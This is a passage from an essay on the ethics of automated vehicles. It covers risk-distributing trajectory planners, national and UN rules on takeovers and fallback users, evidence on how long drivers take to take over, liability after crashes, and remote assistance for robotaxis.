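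Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish what road users expect others to do from what they think others ought to do. Most people expect some drivers to speed, but they don't think drivers should. Drivership means driving as other road users think one ought to, as far as the technology allows. It includes courtesy, but a courteous manoeuvre that is unsafe fails the standard.

This is useful for a list of ethical considerations because it covers choices with no obvious risk of injury, such as whether to let a bus pull out. It is less useful where society has no settled expectation. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist and that no single source records what people expect. A company may therefore have to interpret the public's expectations itself and then judge its own vehicles against that interpretation.

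### Risk in every manoeuvre

The two sides are closer than they appear. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, his second work from the same year, Goodall (2014) finds ethical decisions in ordinary driving, as when a driver crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room. He argues that driving always carries some risk, and that anything that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. Awad and colleagues likewise note that vehicles will have to divide up risk in the more common cases where harm is possible but not certain.

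Risk here means the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Automated vehicles manage risk all the time, and an unavoidable crash is an extreme case in which the probability of harm is close to one. Treating both everyday driving and crashes as questions of risk seems the most useful way to organise a list of ethical considerations. Everyday decisions deserve most of the work because they affect far more people and also influence how often a vehicle ends up in a situation where it can't avoid a crash. The list must still cover unavoidable crashes, because a vehicle will respond to them in some way even if nobody has considered how it should.

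Simply minimising total risk can be unfair. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet would probably be hurt less, so a car that minimises damage would hit her and penalise her for being careful.

### A planner that shares out risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software designed to distribute risk fairly. At each time step, the software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user it has detected. It sorts the paths into levels of validity, gives each path in the best available level a penalty score, and follows the path with the lowest score.

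The planner estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using a model fitted to American crash records. The main input is the sudden change in speed a person would undergo in a collision, which depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle, she undergoes about 94% of the change in speed and the car about 6%. The model treats people outside vehicles as unprotected and ignores age, sex and other personal characteristics.

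The risk part of the cost has four terms:

*J*(risk) = *w*ᴮ*J*ᴮ + *w*ᴱ*J*ᴱ + *w*ᴹ*J*ᴹ − *w*ᴮ*J*ᴿ

| Term | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| *J*ᴮ, Bayes | Average risk per road user | The lowest total risk |
| *J*ᴱ, equality | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Similar risks for everyone |
| *J*ᴹ, maximin | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever its probability | Protecting whoever could be hurt worst |
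| *J*ᴿ, responsibility | Risk to people partly responsible for the danger | Giving those people's risk less weight |

The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts. A fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, acts as a filter. If passing a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the planner stays behind. The planner factors in comfort and progress only while at least one path is fully valid. Otherwise it chooses by risk alone.

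The responsibility term is the most contentious. It can reduce the weight the planner gives to the risk faced by someone who breaks a traffic rule, though never to zero, and Geisslinger and colleagues hope it will discourage people from stepping out in front of cars that always stop. It also assigns motorised road users a small share of responsibility because their vehicles are heavy and fast. But a child who chases a ball into the road has broken a rule too, and the planner could give her risk less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. Goodall's position that a vehicle should protect people whether or not they are at fault is safer for the child.

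### Two principles, two gaps

A simple case shows how these principles can conflict. An automated car with one passenger passes a cyclist as another car, carrying only its driver, comes the other way. The automated car has 2.5 metres of free space to divide between the cyclist and the oncoming car. A collision with the cyclist has a severity of 0.8 for her, and a collision between the cars has a severity of 0.5 for each of the two people in them. All the numbers in the table are invented, and risks are per million passes.

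| Gap to cyclist | Gap to oncoming car | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions between cars | Cyclist's risk | Risk to each person in a car | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 10 | 1 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.5 | **7.0** |
| 2.0 m | 0.5 m | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | **3.0** | 8.4 |

A car that minimises total risk leaves the cyclist 1.5 metres. If the aim is instead to protect whoever faces the highest risk, the car should leave her 2 metres, because nobody's risk is then above 3.0. The wider gap adds 1.4 to the total and shifts risk to the two people in the cars. The passenger chose the ride, but the oncoming driver had no more choice than the cyclist.

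The planner's maximin term is the same for all three gaps, because it measures only how badly someone could be hurt, and a collision would hurt the cyclist equally at each. The equality term favours 2 metres. If the planner combined only the equality term and the Bayes term, which measures total risk, it would choose 2 metres when the equality weight was more than about 37% of the Bayes weight, and 1.5 metres when it was less. The weights in a settings file would therefore determine how close the car passes. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the risk limit for society to settle.

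The table also leaves out the option of waiting behind the cyclist until the other car has gone, as a patient driver would. Waiting nearly eliminates both risks and delays the passenger by a few seconds. A strict enough risk limit would force the car to wait.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was similar. In the collisions that occurred, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car. There were few collisions, so this is weak evidence either way, but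 the support for the ethical planner comes more from the risks it calculated than from injuries it prevented.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the planner's ethics in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem, which is that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, it may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, even though the other driver did not know it was there and could react badly.

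Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore built a planner that also estimates how predictable the car's movements are to others. They tested it in 683 scenarios, setting it to minimise the car's own risk, other people's risk, or an equal mix of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, the equal mix raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk worked worst overall, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer.

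A passenger might reasonably accept that exchange, but a carmaker whose customers want protection for themselves has a commercial reason not to offer it. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because in both sets of simulations the other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues chose by hand how uncertain other drivers would be about it.

### Claims and valences

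In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues deny that a machine can make ethical decisions, and offer a way for people to control its effects. In their ethical valence theory, every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger for those who would be hurt worse. A "valence" is an extra weight that reflects what the public finds acceptable, based on categories such as age group or type of road user. A "profile" is the rule for settling conflicts between claims. One profile favours whoever has the highest valence, unless the passenger faces severe harm.

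Another rule, which draws on the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm as long as no one else's expected harm rises above a set threshold. In the cyclist example, with a harm threshold of 2, the car would leave her 1.5 metres, because a 2-metre gap would expose both people in the cars to an expected harm of 3.0. The rule is meant to protect the worst-off, but its result still depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

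A theory that aims to match public expectations has the same problems as surveys, although Evans and colleagues say valences are not meant to measure popularity and want people to review them regularly. A valence based on age could also be illegal in Germany.

### What official bodies decided

In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules that Awad and colleagues described as the first official guidance on these choices. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a vehicle may sacrifice a few people to save more. The commission also said that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not. For example, a car should not save its passengers by driving onto the pavement and hitting someone.

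Germany later wrote part of this into law. Since 2021 its Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. It therefore may not follow the preference for saving the young recorded in the Moral Machine, however many people share it. A vehicle can still slow down near a school, since that protects children without choosing a victim. A harm model that predicts worse injuries for older people is a harder case, because its use of age could affect whom the car protects.

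The European Commission's expert group took a broader approach in its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which made 20 recommendations. Geisslinger and colleagues write that the group treated dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and called for shared ethical principles to guide how vehicles manage risk. The group also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. This supports treating the everyday choice of passing distance as an ethical decision, but the group did not supply the weights needed to set that distance.

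France's national pilot committee for digital ethics discussed the crash dilemma in a 2021 opinion and made no recommendation on it. That is defensible, since thoughtful people disagree on the question. But engineers still have to choose a default, and they should record that they chose it without official guidance.

### When a vehicle may break a traffic rule

A ban on crossing a solid line needs exceptions, such as when a broken-down lorry or a fallen branch blocks the lane. Goodall takes the branch example from the philosopher Patrick Lin. These exceptions are hard to write because software needs definitions of "obstruction" and "safe" that work even when its sensor data is uncertain.

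California's rules for deploying driverless vehicles, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, require manufacturers to certify that a vehicle is designed to follow traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to enhance someone's safety. Swerving over the line to miss a child clearly qualifies. Going around the branch may not, if the vehicle could wait safely and would only be saving time. The exception probably wouldn't cover crossing double lines to overtake a cyclist either, if the specialists who favored this wanted it only to keep traffic moving.

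German law deals with the branch differently. If a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a remote human supervisor. The decision goes back to a person, who can be asked to justify it. But this takes time, so it does not help with the child.

In ordinary driving, Evans and colleagues treat breaking the traffic code as one drawback to weigh against others. When every available action leads to a collision, they rule out the illegal ones and forbid the vehicle from endangering people who had no part in the situation. They reason that road users rely on the traffic code to settle conflicting claims, so anyone hurt by an illegal manoeuvre could fairly complain. The weakness of this approach is that it could rule out a much gentler collision, such as crossing a solid line and hitting an empty parked car.

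Any exception to a traffic rule should at least require that the vehicle's sensors can detect enough clear road and that the manoeuvre doesn't shift the danger to someone uninvolved. The company should also log each use, because if the fleet uses an exception forty times a week at the same junction, the road markings may be wrong or the software may have started breaking the rule unnecessarily.

### What fleet records could show

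Nobody knows how often real dilemmas occur. Awad and colleagues explain that drivers who die cannot say whether they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed. Driverless fleets could provide better evidence because they record what their sensors detected and which paths the software considered. A planner like the one Geisslinger and colleagues built could count every time it found no path within the risk limit. Investigators could then check how many of those cases involved a choice between people and how many only called for hard braking.

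Such a count would depend on the limit chosen and on what the vehicle had recognised. A system that fails to detect a lorry will not record a dilemma involving it. Sensor data can also make a safe manoeuvre look dangerous. Goodall describes a Virginia Tech study in which cars approached a stationary queue at speed and then moved into a turning lane at the last moment. Researchers often could not tell this from a near crash using the instruments alone, so they studied video of the driver's face for signs of alarm, which would not be possible in an empty taxi.

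Even if a fleet drove 100 million miles without encountering a dilemma, the true rate on similar roads could still be as high as about 3 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. If that upper limit applied to all of those miles, there would be about 90,000 dilemmas a year.

Everyday choices would be much easier to study than unavoidable crashes, because a vehicle can measure its distance from every cyclist it detects. A regulator with access to those measurements could compare passing distances between neighbourhoods, or before and after a software update. If an update cut journey times by moving taxis 20 centimetres closer to cyclists, the regulator could detect the change within days, even if no one had yet been hurt.

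## Whether a person can take a decision back

Decisions made when the car was designed, such as how much room it leaves beside a cyclist, never return to the driver. At Level 3, though, the choice of lane, speed and following distance can return to her at short notice. For example, a driver who hasn't looked at the road since she turned on the automation ten minutes ago may be reading a message from the hospital on the car's screen when the car alerts her to drive. She may then have to make these choices seconds after thinking about something else.

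### From the alert to the steering wheel

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out this handover for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car or van on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation's first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the current version allows 130 km/h. It calls the alert asking the driver to take over a "transition demand". Some causes of the alert, such as a motorway exit, are known in advance. Others, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry, arise during the journey.

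The woman has to notice the alert and move her attention from the screen to the road. She then has to understand the situation there, including anything that changed while she was reading, such as a motorcyclist moving into the space behind her. She can choose what to do and act only after that. The regulation sets times for some of these steps.

| Time after the alert | What the car does | What the woman does |
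|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, gives the alert and clears the message from its screen | Notices the alert and looks up |
| By 4 seconds | Strengthens the warning if she has not taken over | Works out what the traffic is doing |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if she still has not taken over | Can still take over |
| About 19 seconds, from 130 km/h | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared | May be ill, asleep or confused |

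The car must give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in that time and about another 160 while braking. It must keep driving safely throughout, so a slow response need not be dangerous. A quick, wrong response may be worse, because the car gives up control as soon as she takes it.

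The car also has to check beforehand that the driver is available to respond. It must detect at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, within the previous 30 seconds. These signs can show that the driver is awake, but not that she has understood, for example, that the lorry ahead is braking.

If the driver does not respond to the car's request to take over, engineers have already decided where it will stop. The regulation's list of possible stopping areas includes the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. Stopping in a motorway lane protects her from a car that can no longer drive, but exposes her and the people behind to a collision. Pulling over can also cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its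 path. The taxi stopped, then pulled over to get out of the traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

### What the 2026 rules expect of a fallback user

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come as two texts with different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the global technical regulation as a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to put into national law, while UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July.

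Both texts distinguish features that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over driving on request, from those that do not. Before handing over, the system must assess whether the user is "suitably engaged". The test includes contact with the steering wheel and a look at the part of the scene that matters for driving. Drafting papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, divide the view into seven zones, including the windscreen, the side windows and each mirror. A look at one zone may be enough, depending on the situation.

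A hand on the wheel and a glance in the mirror are weak evidence that the woman knows what is happening. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, evidently think so too. Their proposals from the autumn of 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, would change the handover in several ways:

- The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover.
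- The car would give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and intensify it if the user was not re-engaging.
- It would suspend films, games and similar activities that it had allowed only because it was driving.
- It would reduce its own steering and braking gradually as the user took over, and could increase them again if the vehicle responded unsafely.
- If there was too little time for a safe handover, it would stop by itself instead of passing the driving to somebody unprepared.

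The last proposal fixes a clear problem, since an alert two seconds before a collision makes the user responsible without giving them any useful control. The gradual handover is harder to judge. It would help a driver who turned the wheel too sharply in a panic, but it also requires a new decision about when a person is driving badly enough for the car to take back control. If the driver swerves to avoid debris that the sensors have missed, the software may treat this correct response as an error. A list of ethical considerations should record how the engineers chose the threshold for taking back control, and whether the driver or the software prevails when their responses conflict.

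The system can also refuse to hand over control. Under Regulation 157, the driver can override lane keeping at any time, but for features that need no fallback user, the same group of countries wants the system to begin a handover only if it can assess the person as available to drive. That would stop a drunk passenger from taking over a Level 4 car at 70 mph. A sober passenger who wanted to drive would also need the software to assess her as available.

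The guidance to the new rules also allows the car to hand control to the fallback user when a police officer signals it to pull over or avoid a road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as an appropriate response, provided the car manages the situation in the meantime. The woman would then have to work out the traffic and the officer's instruction at the same time.

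None of the proposed changes is settled. A new working group on the rules is due to meet for the first time in The Hague on 7 December and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Manufacturers could put cars on the road under the current wording well before then.

### How long people take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert until the driver steers, brakes or switches the system off. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. The car alerted them to take over when there was no danger, and they could do so when they felt ready. Drivers with no other task took between 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When they had been reading, the median rose to 6.1 seconds, and the slowest response took 21.

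Most drivers in that experiment would have taken over within the ten-second limit, but some would not. The slower drivers may have been taking care, since nobody had told them to hurry. Even so, a rule based only on the typical driver would overlook them. If 50,000 cars each handed over control twice a day, and one handover in a hundred took longer than ten seconds, a car would start to stop by itself a thousand times a day, perhaps often in a lane with moving traffic.

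*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a much shorter average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when the alert used sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or when another task took their eyes off the road. Urgency probably explains much of the difference from Eriksson and Stanton's results, because many of the experiments put an obstacle in the driver's path.

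Zhang and colleagues also found that individual response times varied more where the average was longer. A design that adds two seconds to the typical response can therefore add much more to the slowest ones. Bellet and colleagues give a range of 5 to 25 seconds for the critical period around a transfer, depending on distraction and the surroundings. A company that wants to allow for nearly everyone would have to plan for the upper part of that range, so its cars must detect half a minute ahead that they are reaching their limits. They can do that for a motorway exit, but not for a load that has just fallen off a lorry.

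### Quick takeovers and good ones

A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and still make a poor decision. *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared alerts that came five and seven seconds before a driver would reach an obstacle. With less time, people decided faster, but their decisions were generally worse. They braked more and checked less before changing lanes. A driver who brakes hard because she has had no time to look behind her shifts part of the danger to a motorcyclist following her.

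What drivers do before taking over can affect how well they drive afterwards, even when it doesn't slow their response. In *Is take-over time all that matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) had drivers write an email, read the news or watch a video before taking over. These tasks barely affected how soon the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but distracted drivers kept their lane less well afterwards. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off.

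That figure raises a problem for a ten-second rule. Someone who takes over in time may still drive worse than usual for the next half-minute, on a stretch that was too difficult for the car, such as one with roadworks.

Much of this evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can block the road with a lorry without endangering anybody. *Transition to manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) examines how well such results transfer to real roads by comparing 26 simulator drivers with 12 people driving a Tesla on a public motorway. The Tesla drivers generally took over faster, but the two sets of times were strongly correlated. This supports using simulators to compare alerts, but is less useful for deciding how many seconds a rule should allow for a takeover. The Tesla was also a Level 2 car, so its drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

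A simulator session also cannot reproduce a year of uneventful commuting. Volunteers know that something will happen in the next hour, and Zhang and colleagues found that people responded faster once they had experienced a takeover in the same experiment. An owner may go weeks without one. In 2013 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways and filmed them. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, said in 2017 that some had put on make-up or used their phones, and one had fallen asleep at 55 mph. Google gave up on handing the driving back to the driver.

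Fleet records could fill some of the gap. Researchers for the European Commission tested simple risk measures on American driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to an October paper on GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A regulator could ask for this distance in the minute after every handover and compare it with the distance the same people keep when the car has not been driving for them. Under the proposed UN guidance, tests should include the range of people likely to use a system, not only the company's engineers, who know exactly what the alert means.

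### Who answers for the seconds in between

Legal responsibility usually depends on who was driving, which is hard to determine after a handover. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder that can establish how the system and the driver interacted. Suppose it shows that the woman took the wheel 1.5 seconds before hitting the car in front. She would be recorded as the driver, but the time stamp would not show whether she could have avoided the collision.

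In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term, argues that blaming the nearest human operator protects the automated system and the company behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

The 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows how responsibility can be divided between an operator and a company. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against the complacency that automation produces. Before the crash, Uber had cut its test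 crews from two people to one. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case fits Elish's description, though not perfectly. Vasquez was partly at fault, because she had neglected the job she was there to do. But Uber had disabled the emergency braking and relied on her attention alone, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez, whose mistake came last.

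In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how the public divides blame. Participants read about invented crashes in which a car shared between two drivers, human or machine, killed a pedestrian. If only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that juries, if left to set safety standards, could be too lenient on faulty systems, and that national rules might be needed.

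In August 2025 a Miami jury divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on him and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

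The split fits the experiments, since the driver got the larger share of the blame when both had failed. The punitive award points the other way, because the jury was willing to punish a company severely for its part. This is a single case, and Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the result or order a new trial.

Neither car in these crashes issued a takeover request. Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to be watching throughout, whereas a Level 3 user is allowed to look away. People who put most of the blame on a distracted supervisor may be more forgiving towards a fallback user whom the manufacturer told to relax, but the experiments of Awad and colleagues did not test ten-second handovers, so they don't establish this.

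### Feeling responsible

Legal responsibility does little to prevent a crash unless the driver also feels responsible at the time. *Who's in charge?* (Erhardsson and Lidander, 2020), a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, distinguishes a driver's "objective" responsibility, which comes from the law and the manual, from her "subjective" responsibility, which is what she believes she has to do. Erhardsson and Lidander found that subjective responsibility depends on the driving environment, how much control the driver has, and her trust in and experience of automation. They also designed symbols to tell drivers when they were responsible, but concluded that a symbol alone was not enough. The pandemic prevented their planned test in real traffic, so this conclusion rests on a survey and interviews.

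Suryana goes further in a proposition accompanying the Delft dissertation, claiming that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The dissertation bases this on studies of people who used partly automated cars, and "the only way" is a strong claim to draw from them. If it is even roughly right, it is a problem for anyone who relies on drivers to supervise the car. A driver whose car has driven smoothly for 5,000 miles learns that there is no hazard, and making the car drive worse to keep her alert would be absurd.

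It also suggests that expecting a fallback user to feel responsible nearly contradicts the appeal of Level 3, which is that she can stop worrying. Engineers would do better to assume that she feels no responsibility until the alert, and to design the handover accordingly.

### The British user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is driving, and commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light while she is reading, she will not be prosecuted, and the company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, seat belts and the condition of the car, and must be fit to drive. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, so victims do not first have to prove that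 the software was defective.

After the car issues a transition demand, the user stays protected until the time allowed for the transition runs out, whether or not she has taken over. She is considerably better off than somebody like Vasquez, because nobody can blame the user for failing to watch when the law didn't require it. The company also has a reason to allow enough time, since it is responsible for the driving until the period ends.

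But one second after the deadline, the woman has the legal duties of any other driver, though Merat and colleagues' results suggest that she may steer unsteadily for another half-minute. If she hits someone in that time, a court will have to decide whether to compare her with a careful driver who had been watching all along or with one who had just looked up from a screen. The second comparison seems fairer to her, but it would make it harder for the injured person to show that anybody was at fault. That is a good reason to make sure that compensation does not depend on proving fault. The government plans to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet faced such a case.

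### Help from a control room

A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, but people still take back some of its decisions. A British paper for the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists remote termination and remote fleet management as kinds of remote support, along with remote assistance and remote driving. In remote termination, staff disable a feature until further notice, while in remote fleet management they observe vehicles without driving them.

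Delay matters most in remote driving. If the picture reaches the control room a quarter of a second late, a vehicle moving at 30 mph has already travelled more than three metres, and it travels further while the person reacts and the command is sent back. An assistant answering a question from a stationary taxi can wait for the picture. For this reason companies prefer to describe their staff as advisers. Waymo's assistants see data from its vehicles' cameras and other sensors, and answer questions or suggest a path. The company says the vehicle makes the final decision and can reject a suggestion.

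A remote assistant who only advises an automated vehicle can still determine what it does. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on, which would have required the taxi to stay stopped. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. Under SAE's definitions the assistant was not driving, yet the safety of a child about to cross would have depended on the assistant's judgement.

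The remote assistant had only a screen and a yes-or-no question, whereas a human driver beside the bus would have had a wider view, heard children's voices and perhaps remembered the street. Engineers decide how to phrase that question, how much of the scene to show with it and what the taxi does if the answer conflicts with its sensors. If the software detects flashing red lights with fairly high confidence, the taxi should probably not act on one person's "no" without a second check. These engineering choices are all design-time transfers, although they concern a decision that a person makes live.

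American politicians pressed Waymo for details about its remote assistants early in 2026. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February that some of them work in the Philippines. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, the company said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 taxis, or roughly one for every 43. That is too few people to drive all the taxis remotely, and the system depends on the taxis not all needing help at once.

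Many Waymo taxis needed human help at the same time on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo explained afterwards that its taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes asked for confirmation. So many requests arrived that some vehicles waited for an answer and added to the congestion. An engineer checking these cautious requests one at a time might have approved every one, but they caused harm because thousands of vehicles following the same rule sent them to a small group of people at once.

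Regulators are only starting to deal with this. The British paper suggests that the UN group might develop requirements for what a system does when the remote support it expects does not arrive. In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened a consultation in July 2026 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance, and will take comments until July 2027. Until there are rules, the public learns about staffing and errors mainly from senators, accident investigators and companies that choose to disclose them. An operator's ethical considerations should include at least how many requests one assistant may handle, how long a passenger may wait, and which questions no assistant should be able to answer alone.

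### Keeping or removing the human fallback

The experiments strongly support the case for automated vehicles that never need a person to take over. People respond slowly or badly when they have been doing something else, and the better a system becomes, the less practice they get. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, Frank Mütze, the group's automation specialist, says that expecting people to monitor a system for long periods and then intervene in a split second is "a recipe for disaster". He was criticizing driver assistance, but Google drew much the same conclusion from the employee who fell asleep. A car with no fallback user could also carry people who cannot drive.

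Supporters of a human fallback can answer that a system without one has to handle everything in its domain, and engineers can't yet promise that it will on every road people want to use. A person can move a stranded car out of an ambulance's way, follow an officer's gestures or keep driving when fog closes the area to the automated system. Without that person, those problems are left to a control room that may be busy. Some people also want the freedom to drive their own car.

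These arguments can be reconciled, because a person can be useful even when safety doesn't depend on her. If the car can always bring itself to a safe stop, the woman can help when she is ready, and nobody depends on her when she is not. If it can stop only in the fast lane of a motorway, safety does depend on her, whatever the manual says, and the evidence suggests that she is unreliable. Regulators should therefore test how the car stops as severely as they test how it drives. The UN group has left part of this work for its next phase, including cases where the place a car stopped itself may have contributed to a collision.

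*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), asks regulators not to transfer responsibility to the user while the system is driving. It also warns them not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise. A manufacturer that accepts responsibility while the system is driving has to pay when its Level 3 car crashes, which may be one reason why so few manufacturers sell such cars.

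Level 3 cars remain rare in late 2026. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed there to 95 km/h, but in January 2026 it confirmed that the revised S-Class would go on sale without the system. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its own Level 3 system by August 2025 because of the cost and doubts about demand, according to Reuters. In December 2025, China approved two models for use on certain roads, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox at up to 80 km/h. General Motors and Ford both aim to offer eyes-off driving in 2028.

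Meanwhile, carmakers are selling Level 2 systems that steer in cities as well as on motorways, including one Mercedes-Benz is now bringing to the United States. Under the UN's rules for such systems, published by EUR-Lex, there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". A buyer who could have read in a traffic jam with a Level 3 system must instead supervise the car for the whole trip, even though it handles nearly everything. The driver also gets no ten-second warning when the car makes a mistake.

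## Whether a list of decisions can be complete

A car can alert its driver or stop itself only for reasons that someone thought of beforehand and built into its software. Similarly, a list of ethical considerations can include only what its writers thought of. People who work on automated vehicles disagree about how serious this limit is.

One side thinks people can list driving decisions well enough. Traffic law is finite, and Heikoop and colleagues broke ordinary driving into 447 skills, rules and knowledge-based behaviours. The European code for developers has only 155 main questions. On this view, anyone who finds a gap can add an entry without abandoning the method.

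The other side thinks that important decisions come to light only when something goes wrong. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a committee of the US Congress that the AI in these vehicles is good at what it has been taught and "bad at surprises". His examples included driverless taxis that ran over pressurized fire hoses and dragged fallen power lines down a street.

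Much of the disagreement is about how specific a list's entries are. An entry such as "protect other road users" covers the fire hose, but it would not make an engineer think of one. An entry for what the taxi should do if a hose lies across the road would, but nobody could write every entry in that much detail. A fleet can also be safer than human drivers without a complete list. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo says its taxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than people do. That figure is a poor measure of the questions Waymo missed, since a taxi can drive past a school bus many times before it hits a child.

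Official records of three failures give a better idea of what a list of decisions can leave out. In each case, the company may never have listed the decision, may have listed it and chosen a bad answer, or may have chosen a good answer that the vehicle carried out badly. The right repair depends on which of these happened, because a better rule will not help a vehicle that misreads the scene.

### What a car does after a crash

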